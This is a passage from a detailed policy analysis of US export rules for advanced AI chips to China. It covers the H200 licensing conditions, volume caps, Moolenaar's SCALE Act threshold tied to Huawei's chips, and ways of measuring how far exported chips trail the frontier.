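BIS's summary of the rule adds that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the regulatory text does not repeat this condition. If BIS enforces it, no chip launched after 15 January 2026 will qualify, however slow. If it doesn't, Nvidia or AMD could launch a new chip with a TPP of 20,999, sell it in the United States and then apply to export it. Under either reading, faster chips would not become eligible as the frontier advances.

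The actual lag therefore grows until officials rewrite the numbers. Blackwell had been shipping for about a year when the rule came out, and has now been shipping for about two. Rubin has also arrived, and Amazon and Google Cloud were already using Rubin systems at the start of December, according to 郑 (2026), in *黄仁勋在闭门问询中错过GTC，英伟达收涨2.7%*. The bandwidth limit was 81 percent of the B300's bandwidth, but is only about 30 percent of the 22,000 gigabytes per second Nvidia announced for Rubin.

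BIS could restore an 18-month lag by raising the limits every year or so, as earlier administrations did for supercomputers. So far the rule has been stricter than the plan. CNAS, which opposes the sales, accepts that the American lead in computing power would widen if exports stayed fixed while American capacity kept roughly tripling each year, as it has historically. It thinks a wider lead would reduce the harm but not remove it.

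### A detour through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America first.

This detour lets the government collect its 25 percent through an import tariff, which Trump imposed on the H200 and the MI325X on 14 January. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and CNAS suggests that charging for the chips on their way into the United States may be a way around that ban. The government had asked for a share of H20 sales without any such mechanism.

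An independent laboratory must test the chips while they are in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal. It tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time, and exporters who use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

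Testing would catch a company that shipped a better chip under the H200's name, but this kind of cheating is fairly unlikely because the H200 is a mass-market product with published specifications. Critics worry more about where the chips go afterwards, which the laboratory does not check. The requirement's main practical effect may be to provide a reason to route the chips through American customs.

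### Who may use the chips

An exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no buyer on the relevant US blacklists is involved. It must also describe the security of the building that will house the chips and how the buyer screens its own customers.

Many of the buyers are cloud companies, which rent computing power to others. For these buyers, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. For a Chinese cloud company, that could be nearly every customer. The cloud company must also promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company like Alibaba, which rents out computing power and publishes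 open-weight models, from publishing the weights of any model it trained on H200s.

CNAS considers these safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. The exporter depends on what its Chinese customer reports, and Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services. The buyer can also pass the chips on once they are in China. CNAS cites Sophgo, a company that Huawei probably used as a front to get nearly three million chips from TSMC. Another difficulty is that the Chinese military buys from ordinary companies. A CSET study found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations with several military AI contracts were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

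CNAS wants BIS to require chips that can verify their location, which Nvidia has reportedly developed. Location verification could reveal that someone had moved a chip to a military site, but a military user could still rent the same chip over the internet.

The rule is stricter for Chinese companies operating abroad. Alibaba can apply under the new policy to buy H200s for a data centre in China, but its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial. This partly addresses the concern of the American AI executives who told Albergotti that Chinese companies would use the chips to build cheap data centres around the world. Alibaba could still serve foreign customers from China, though some would object to sending their data there and the distance would slow responses.

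### American customers first

The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips. Factories must not fill the Chinese orders with capacity they would otherwise use to make equally or more advanced chips for American users.

CNAS doubts that anyone could honestly sign this. The H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and packaging as Blackwell, and TSMC's chief executive had said that the company's advanced capacity was “about three times short” of demand. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce, and SK Hynix, which has roughly 60 percent of the world market, had sold its entire output through 2026.

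On a strict reading, this condition would rule out almost any newly made H200. But the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, so it must have read the condition more loosely or accepted that the chips would come from existing stock. Making 600,000 new H200s uses roughly enough processor silicon for 300,000 Blackwells, because each of a Blackwell's two dies is about as big as the H200's one. The certification also protects only customers in the United States, so an exporter could make a buyer in Britain or Japan wait.

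### Half of American sales

The rule also caps China's purchases of a chip at 50 percent of what American customers have bought for use in the United States since the chip first went on sale. BIS measures both totals in TPP, but for a single model this gives the same result as counting chips.

For the H200, CNAS estimated the cap from data published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Epoch put total sales of Hopper chips at 4.3 million by the end of 2025. From the timing of those sales, CNAS judged that about two million were H200s, and it assumed that 85 percent went to American customers:

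2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Half of the American share of MI325X sales adds the equivalent of about 41,000 H200s, bringing the total to almost 900,000. If the government also approved the H100 and every other chip below the limits, the total would be 2.3 million. CNAS thought this less likely because the 25 percent tariff applies only to the H200 and the MI325X.

The estimate could easily be off by a few hundred thousand chips. CNAS inferred the 85 percent from where the world's AI supercomputers are, not from Nvidia's shipments. Exporters must tell BIS how many chips were actually shipped in the United States, but the rule doesn't require anyone to publish that number.

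CNAS compared this total with what Chinese factories might make in 2026, which it estimated at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. That figure is the average of two very different forecasts, equivalent to about 227,000 and 555,000 H200s, so the cap is between 1.6 and 3.9 times a year's Chinese production. But China could fill the cap only once, while its factories produce more chips every year. The cap will barely rise because American customers had largely stopped buying H200s by 2025.

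According to CNAS, 900,000 H200s would be enough to train models that match or beat the best American models of the time. If ten Chinese companies shared the chips equally, each would have 90,000. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could complete a large training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A Chinese company could therefore still train a very large model under the cap, which mostly limits how many companies can do so at once and how much computing power is left to run the trained models.

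As a useful side effect, the cap prevents Nvidia from using this route to sell a chip designed only for China, as the H20 was. The cap is half of American sales, and such a chip would have none.

None of these conditions binds the government. An application that fails one of them goes back to a presumption of denial, which officials can override. CNAS therefore calls the rule a statement of current policy rather than a hard constraint.

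### The argument over the sale

Administration officials told Albergotti that too few H200s would reach China to matter in the competition for customers abroad. They had not yet announced a limit but could control the number through licences. They also expected the sales to slow Huawei down.

If the sales are too small to help Alibaba compete abroad, they are probably also too small to take many customers from Huawei. The best defence of the policy is that a modest number of chips might be enough to keep Chinese developers writing for CUDA, even if Huawei sells every chip it can make. China's plans lend this some support. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could import limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Developers building new models would then stay on CUDA, but Huawei would get the rest of the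 market.

Officials also took signs that the Chinese Communist Party might limit imports as evidence that the Party, too, expected American chips to weaken the incentive to build Chinese ones. They may well have been right about the Party's view. But a government that expects this has good reason to keep imports small, and in that case the policy cannot harm Huawei much.

Gregory Allen of CSIS drew a different conclusion from Huawei's weakness. He told Albergotti that Nvidia would sell many chips in China because Huawei's were "lousy", and that they were lousy because of export controls. The first Trump administration had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced manufacturing. The Council on Foreign Relations also thought Huawei was falling further behind. An Nvidia spokesman replied that the controls had only helped foreign competitors and cost American taxpayers tens of billions of dollars.

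Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, objected that the administration was contradicting itself. He argued that it had resisted oversight of AI on the grounds that America was in a race with China, and was now arming China.

CNAS was more concerned about later exports. It expected chipmakers to cite the H200 as a precedent when they asked to sell better chips, and thought a similar rule for Blackwell would enormously increase China's capacity. A standing 18-month lag would have allowed better chips to be sold on a schedule. Albergotti was calmer than either side and thought that even the worst outcome, in which the sales helped China somewhat but didn't keep its companies on Nvidia's technology, would not be catastrophic.

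### What China bought

Almost no H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents in January that the chips could not enter, and the government told technology companies not to buy them “unless necessary”. CNAS thought this vagueness might help Beijing keep demand for Huawei's chips high and give it something to offer at its next summit with Trump.

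In the spring, the US Commerce Department approved about ten companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any chips by May. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been “minimal exports” so far. Reuters reported the same day that the US had approved three more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

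In August China began to let some chips in, case by case. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

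By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At 700 watts each, they would need 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or cooling. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips on the mainland, and small quantities had arrived by indirect routes.

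Nvidia's accounts suggest a similar number of deliveries. The company had $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. The Institute for Progress estimated the price of an H200 at $40,000 to $55,000, so those sales would equal about 44,000 to 60,000 chips, enough for about five companies to receive 10,000 each.

The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to explain, because at the same prices it would be worth at least $24 billion, ten times what Nvidia reported. Most of the chips may not yet have counted as licensed sales to China, or the two sources may have overestimated their number. The table compares the figures.

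| | H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders reported by April 2026 | more than 2 million |
| American cap, as CNAS estimated it | 850,000 |
| Reportedly in Hong Kong in November | 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's sales from August to October | 44,000 to 60,000 |

Beijing's limit was much tighter than Washington's, and Chinese companies received perhaps 5 to 7 percent of what the American cap would have allowed. A company with 10,000 H200s would need more than nine months for a training run that 90,000 could finish in one month. The record therefore provides little evidence about whether the American conditions would have held if China had bought as much as the American cap allowed.

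Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips was strong. By late October, mainland buyers were paying more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, roughly triple what it had cost the previous autumn. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export controls. Those orders were worth more than $35 billion at list prices, nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales in the quarter.

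### The halt

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told analysts the company had left such sales out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Bloomberg also reported the halt in an article carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

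Beijing's restrictions are the obvious explanation, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to a full warehouse. Pressure in Congress for tighter controls may also have contributed.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened. The halt seems to have continued after his return, since *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) still listed it among the changes he came back to. In early December he was again defending licensed sales and arguing that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

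Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. H200 sales under the 50 percent cap would fit that principle, but his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, did not mention resuming them.

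## A limit tied to China's own chips

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chip but still better than anything Huawei sells. Moolenaar, the House committee chairman who had objected to the H20 sales, thinks the comparison with Huawei should decide what American companies may export. In a letter to Lutnick dated 25 August 2025, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, he proposed a "rolling technical threshold". Under it, American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the most advanced one Chinese factories make "at a commercially relevant scale". He also proposed limiting China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's.

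Moolenaar objected to both of the administration's ideas that summer, the "fourth best" chip and the cut-down Blackwell, because both limits would rise with Nvidia's progress. He wanted the limit to rise only when Chinese chips improved, and controls on chipmaking equipment were slowing that improvement. He did not want a complete ban, because he thought Chinese companies would stay dependent on American chips if they could buy ones slightly better than China's own.

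### How the threshold would work

BIS would define the limit by TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess how good China's chips are and how many its factories can make. BIS would use that assessment to set the limit and estimate China's total computing power.

The same limit would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. Moolenaar saw renting as a safer way to keep those customers on American technology, because the cloud company can check who they are, log each job and block military users or very large training runs. Nvidia would sell the chips to Microsoft or Amazon instead.

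The letter did not say how much better "marginally" meant. Moolenaar later settled on 10 percent, which makes it possible to work an example with Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's leading AI chip when he wrote. According to the reference page *Ascend 910*, 384 of these chips together reach 300,000 trillion operations per second. At 16 bits, that gives each chip a TPP of:

300,000 ÷ 384 × 16 = 12,500

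The table uses a figure of about 12,000, which the comparison with the H200 in AI Frontiers implies. The bandwidth figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

| | Ascend 910C | Limit (10% higher) | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,000 | 13,200 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 9.0 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,200 | 3,520 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
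| Interconnect (GB/s) | 784 | 862 | 900 | 900 |

The H200 exceeds every limit. The H20 has less than a fifth of the permitted TPP, but its memory bandwidth is 14 percent over the limit and its interconnect 4 percent over. Moolenaar's threshold would therefore have blocked sales of the H20, which the administration had just agreed to license. The threshold would have allowed sales of the A100, the chip that the first controls were written to restrict in 2022.

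The density limit would make Nvidia waste scarce manufacturing capacity. The 910C spreads its processing over about 1,330 square millimetres of silicon because Huawei cannot use the newest factories. An American chip with the maximum TPP would need just as much silicon to stay under the limit, about 1.6 times as much as an H100 uses. Moolenaar left density out of the bill he based on the idea.

### What counts as commercial scale

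He introduced the bill, the SCALE Act, in April 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), it would allow exports of chips with up to 110 percent of the performance of those China makes in quantity, and cap total computing power at 5 percent of America's, half the figure in the letter.

The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also defines commercial scale. A Chinese chip counts only if it is in sustained production and made in large enough numbers to meet at least 25 percent of annual demand from China and the other countries the bill covers. Prototypes do not count, and neither do chips that a Chinese company designs but has made abroad. If no chip meets the test, the Commerce Department must refuse every application.

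The chips' origin matters because many of Huawei's were only partly Chinese. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The Council on Foreign Relations thought Chinese factories might have made few or none of the 910C's dies, although the *Ascend 910* page lists China's SMIC as their manufacturer. If the Council's suspicion is right, the chip in the worked example would not count under the bill.

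It also helps explain why estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ so much. The Commerce Department thought Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips at home. According to the Council, people familiar with the company's plans put the number at 300,000 to 400,000. AI Frontiers cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 800,000, and Epoch arrived at the same number, which the Council had used only as a very aggressive assumption. The lowest and highest figures could both be roughly right if the lowest covers what China could make by itself and the highest includes chips built from foreign parts.

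The letter compared Commerce's 200,000 with "around 14 million" chips that American companies were deploying that year. The larger figure seems to be the total installed rather than one year's purchases. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators in total by the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million worldwide that year. Huawei was far behind on either measure.

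For 2026, Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips of three main types. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same processor but different memory. Huawei gave them smaller dies than the 910C, probably because SMIC produces too many defects on large ones. It also seems to have given the 950PR slower memory because high-bandwidth memory was scarce. As a result, Huawei's newest chips have a lower TPP than the one they replace. The choice of reference chip therefore changes what Nvidia could sell:

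| Reference chip | Estimated output in 2026 | TPP limit | Memory bandwidth limit (GB/s) | H20 allowed? | H200 allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 430,000 | 13,200 | 3,520 | No | No |
| 950PR | 750,000 | 8,800 | 1,760 | No | No |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 8,800 | 4,400 | Yes | No |

Only the 950PR comes close to passing the 25 percent test, and whether it passes depends on what "demand" means. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by April. Adding those orders to Huawei's output puts demand at 3.5 million chips or more, a quarter of which is at least 875,000. The 950PR falls short of that, so Commerce would have to refuse all exports. But if demand means the chips that Chinese companies actually obtained, the 950PR probably passes easily. The bill leaves the estimate to the commerce secretary, who could turn the limit into a ban by choosing the first definition.

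Even if the 950PR qualified, Nvidia could not simply design a chip just under the limit. The bill copies the H200 rule's volume cap, which allows no sales of a chip made only for China. Nvidia would need a product that Americans already buy. Its RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which Epoch considers similar to the 950PR, might work. The bill also does not require Commerce to approve a sale, even of a chip below every limit.

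Congress has shown more interest in other approaches. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were adding three export-control measures to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts. The SCALE Act was not among them.

### Could Beijing manipulate the limit?

If Washington allowed exports to match whatever Huawei announced, Huawei could unveil a very fast prototype, and Chinese companies could then buy American chips that matched it. AI Frontiers and the SCALE Act both try to prevent this by counting only chips that China makes in quantity. Raising the limit would then be expensive, because Huawei would have to build hundreds of thousands of the chips, and if it could do that, it would have a real competitor to Nvidia's product.

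Specifications can mislead without any deception. On paper the 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's TPP, but the Council cites research by DeepSeek that found only 60 percent of its performance in use. An American chip with 110 percent of the 910C's TPP could therefore be well over 10 percent better in practice:

1.1 × 0.80 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.47

This assumes that the American chip performs as well relative to its specifications as the H100 does. A regulator could correct for the difference by testing the chips, but neither the letter nor the bill requires tests of Chinese chips.

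Hiding a good chip would keep the limit low and protect Huawei from competition, but Beijing can protect Huawei more simply by blocking imports, as it did with the H20 and for months with the H200. The specifications of a mass-market chip would also be hard to hide from the many engineers who have to program it.

Hiding the number of chips is more tempting, because the cap leaves more room for imports if American analysts underestimate China's total computing power. To get as much as possible from Washington, Beijing would want its best chip to look good and its total output to look small. These aims conflict, because a chip must appear plentiful before it can raise the limit. This conflict is an advantage of combining a quality threshold with a quantity cap, although neither Moolenaar nor AI Frontiers makes the point.

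The SCALE Act would forbid Commerce to lower the limit from one year to the next unless it told Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it. This would give exporters some certainty, but if a mistaken estimate set the limit too high, the error would be hard to reverse.

### How far the two kinds of limit drift apart

In December 2025 the Council compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published product plans. Nvidia's best chip had about five times the TPP of Huawei's, and the Council expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027.

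The chips released in 2026 have widened the gap faster than that. Epoch's comparisons imply that Nvidia's Rubin does about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 140,000. The Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, so the ratio is already about 17.5. The table shows how this affects three possible limits.

| | Best US chip | Half of the best US chip | 18 months behind | 10% above China's best |
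|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 60,000 (B300) | 30,000 | 15,832 (H200) | 13,200 (910C) |
| December 2026 | 140,000 (Rubin) | 70,000 | 36,000 (B200) | 8,800 (950) |
| December 2027, on current plans | 140,000 (Rubin) | 70,000 | 60,000 (B300) | 17,600 (960DT) |

When Trump approved the H200, an 18-month lag and Moolenaar's threshold would have permitted fairly similar processing speeds. A year later, the lag would permit four times as much TPP as the threshold, and a 50 percent discount would permit eight times as much. As with the B30A, 4-bit arithmetic accounts for part of the gap, but the gap is still far larger than the effect of choosing a 20 percent margin over a 10 percent one.

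The gap might narrow in 2027. Epoch reports that the next version of Rubin has probably slipped to 2028. In September 2026, Huawei moved its Ascend 960DT up by three quarters, to early 2027. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 9,600 gigabytes per second, twice the H200's. Once Huawei made enough of them, even a limit tied to China's own chips would allow the H200.

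Another version, the 960PR, could raise the limit much further. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that its 4-bit speed would be double what people had expected. If that means twice the figure in Huawei's 2025 plan, the chip would have a TPP of 32,000 and the limit would rise to 35,200, just below the B200's TPP. But the chip is still only planned, and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted that Huawei admitted when it announced the new dates that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

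Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If so, a limit that matches Huawei's chips would impose a similar lag, roughly twice the 18 months that officials described for the H200. The lag would shorten automatically if Huawei caught up.

### Capping the total

The threshold limits the performance of each chip, but Chinese companies could still buy large numbers of them. Moolenaar called this "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips" and proposed the 10 percent cap to prevent it. BIS would add China's own production to the chips sold there and refuse licences that would take the total over the cap. The SCALE Act's version also counts computing power that Chinese companies rent or own abroad.

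An AI Frontiers article proposed a looser version in the same month as the bill. It would let American companies sell chips that match, but do not exceed, China's widely available ones. Sales could continue until the American lead in total computing power fell to about 8 or 9 to one, from a current lead the article estimated at 9 to 12 to one. The article takes as given that the administration wants to export chips, and its proposal is meant to be the least harmful way to do so. It argues that the H200 rule's cap of half of American sales is too generous because it limits sales of particular chips without regard to China's total computing power.

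Some arithmetic shows how different these caps are. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates that China has computing power equivalent to 2.5 million to 2.8 million H100s. If the United States has 10 times as much, it has the equivalent of about 26.5 million H100s, using the midpoint of that range.

| Cap | Most China could have (million H100s) | Room for imports (million H100s) |
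|---|---|---|
| 5% of the US total (SCALE Act) | 1.3 | None |
| 10% of the US total (Moolenaar's letter) | 2.65 | None |
| US lead of 9 to one | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| US lead of 8 to one | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Under the SCALE Act, China would already have twice the permitted total, and Commerce would refuse every licence by default. Even the loosest cap would allow only about a third of the H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by April.

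These results depend heavily on the estimates behind them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also gives a tenfold American lead, but the Institute for Progress (IFP) put the lead in AI supercomputing capacity at fivefold. CSIS's count of chips, which ignores their quality, gives a ratio of only about three to one. At five to one, China would have double what Moolenaar's letter allowed. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 also differ, from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. If the extra 600,000 were all 910Cs, they would equal about 450,000 H100s, more than all the imports that a nine-to-one target would allow.

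AI Frontiers accepts that the ratio is hard to estimate and criticises Moolenaar's plan to update it once a year. One bad estimate could lead officials to wrongly approve or block a year's orders, and any chips wrongly approved would stay in use long after analysts had corrected the mistake. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that arrived before the tighter controls of 2023. The article suggests using industry sources as well as intelligence, then deciding which error would be worse. A government should choose a stricter ratio if it worries more about underestimating China than about needlessly harming American companies, and a looser one if the reverse is true.

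Neither proposal deals with what happens as the American total grows. If American computing power tripled in a year, as it roughly has in the past, it would reach about 80 million H100s. Huawei would add about 0.9 million to China's total, going by Epoch's estimate for 2026. Ignoring other Chinese makers and worn-out chips, the 10 percent cap would then leave room for:

79.5 × 0.10 − (2.65 + 0.88) ≈ 4.4 million H100s

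That is more than twice the number of H200s that Chinese companies had ordered. Moolenaar rejected using American progress to set the limit on individual chips, but a percentage cap would use it to set the limit on the total. The cap also fits poorly with his wish for an "ever-widening gap", since the ratio could stay at 10 to one forever. The SCALE Act's 5 percent cap would allow only about 0.4 million, which may be a good reason to choose the stricter number.

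### Would buyers stay dependent?

Better software could help an American chip keep customers even if the chip itself is only 10 percent better than Huawei's. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. A developer facing such problems would probably choose an American chip over a Huawei chip with the same specifications, and perhaps even over one with slightly better specifications.

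The exported chip would have to be priced competitively. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, so a chip with 10 percent more memory bandwidth would have to cost about $22,000 to offer the same bandwidth per dollar. That is well below the reported price of an H200. Nvidia could charge more because of its software, but probably not twice as much.

Other writers think the chance has passed. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that the United States is already out of China's AI chip market, and Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* reports that Chinese companies increasingly design their products for domestic chips. The Council, however, thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get a better chip. If so, a China-pegged limit has an advantage, because Beijing could not get a better offer by holding out and would have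 to wait for Huawei to improve.

The SCALE Act also aims to slow Huawei down, which is a separate goal from dependence, by "crowding out" Chinese chipmakers in their own market. But Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so American chips would mostly add to China's supply, as IFP argued.

The caps make it even harder for American chips to crowd out Chinese ones. With the American lead at 9 to 1, Chinese companies could import the equivalent of about 0.3 million H100s, while Huawei makes 0.9 million a year. American companies would supply about a quarter of the combined total. Moolenaar predicted in his letter that they would "dominate the Chinese market", but on the same figures his 10 percent cap would let them sell nothing at first.

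## How the distance is measured

Officials and their critics have measured the lag in product generations, in months, as a percentage of the best chip's performance, by cluster size and as a margin over Huawei's best chip. These measures often give different results. The H20 has less than 2 percent of the processing performance of Nvidia's current Rubin chip but about a fifth of its memory bandwidth.

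### Six chips compared

| Chip | First shipped | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Power (watts) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Early 2024 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 96 | 900 | 400 | $10,000–13,000 |
| H200 | Mid-2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 141 | 900 | 700 | $40,000–55,000 |
| B30A (as reported) | Never | 30,000 | 4,000 | 144 | Unknown | Unknown | $22,500 |
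| B300 | Mid-2025 | 60,000 | 8,000 | 288 | 1,800 | 1,100–1,400 | $40,000–53,000 |
| Rubin | About August 2026 | 140,000 | 19,200 | 288 | 3,000 | 1,800–2,300 | Unknown |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,752 | 4,000 | 144 | 2,016 | Unknown | About $20,000 |

The Rubin specifications come from Nvidia's product page, except for power, which comes from AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, a secondary source. The power figure is plausible because Nvidia says that 100 megawatts can run 40,000 Rubin chips, which is 2,500 watts per chip including the building's other power use. The Ascend specifications come from a Huawei white paper summarised in *Ascend 910*, and Epoch AI assumed the Ascend price. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps Blackwell B30A For China* calculated the B30A's memory by halving the B300's.

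The next table measures each chip against Rubin, the frontier in December 2026, and in the last row against Huawei's chip.

| | H20 | H200 | B30A | B300 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia generations behind | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | n/a |
| Years between first shipments | 2.5 | 2 | n/a | 1 | None |
| Share of Rubin's TPP | 1.7% | 11% | 21% | 43% | 6% |
| Share of Rubin's memory bandwidth | 21% | 25% | 21% | 42% | 21% |
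| Share of Rubin's interconnect | 30% | 30% | Unknown | 60% | 67% |
| Chips needed to match the TPP of a 72-chip Rubin rack | 4,257 | 637 | 336 | 168 | 1,152 |
| TPP as a multiple of the Ascend 950DT's | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 1 |

By total processing performance (TPP), the H20 ranks last and the B30A scores nearly twice as high as the H200. By memory bandwidth, the H200 ranks above the B30A, which matches the H20 and Huawei's chip. By interconnect, Huawei's chip ranks above every other chip except Rubin.

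Huawei's lag in years also depends on which specification is compared. Epoch AI puts it at four years because the 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which shipped in 2022. But Nvidia reached the 950DT's memory bandwidth only in 2024 and passed its interconnect speed only with Rubin. The lags in memory bandwidth and processing speed should differ more for the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027. If its memory bandwidth is 9,600 gigabytes per second, as ServerNews reported, it would trail Nvidia by about half a year in bandwidth and by more than four years in processing speed.

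### Generations and months

Nvidia decides what counts as a generation. The H20 and the H200 are both Hopper chips, so a rule that permitted chips one generation behind Blackwell would have allowed both, although the H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance of the H20. Generations also vary in length. Nvidia took about two years to get from the H100 to the B200 and about 20 months from the B200 to Rubin.

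Nvidia has changed how it counts chips. It first called its Rubin rack NVL144 and then NVL72, according to Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps reference pages on AI hardware. The larger number counts both dies in each package, and counting that way would halve every per-chip figure for Rubin.

A lag in months needs a starting date. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, Huang "officially launched" Rubin in January 2026. Customers began receiving it around August. By 1 December, according to 박, shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month. An 18-month lag would make Rubin exportable in July 2027 if officials counted from the launch, in February 2028 if they counted from first shipments, and in June 2028 if they counted from when shipments reached 1,000 racks a month. Counting from the launch would let Nvidia make its chips exportable sooner by announcing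 them earlier.

Huawei's dates are just as ambiguous. The company planned to open its Ascend 950 cloud service in China on 30 September and worldwide on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first cluster built on the 950DT started operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). None of these dates shows when Huawei was making the chip in quantity, which is the test in Moolenaar's bill.

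Past rates of progress make it possible to convert months into percentages. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. They found that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 years to double. A chip that is 18 months behind would therefore have these shares of the frontier chip's performance:

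16-bit speed: 2^(−1.5 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 48%

Memory bandwidth: 2^(−1.5 ÷ 3.3) ≈ 73%

For processing speed, an 18-month lag is about the same as the 50 percent reduction Trump suggested for Blackwell. For memory bandwidth, a 50 percent reduction is equivalent to a lag of more than three years. These are long-run averages, and a single product can differ greatly from them. Rubin, for example, has 2.4 times the B300's memory bandwidth and shipped about a year later.

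### What TPP rewards

Multiplying by bit length only partly corrects for low-precision arithmetic. A chip still gets a higher TPP if it runs more than twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, as Nvidia's B300 does. The B300 does 4-bit operations 1.5 times as fast as the earlier B200, which raises its TPP by at least 50 percent, but it is no faster with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*.

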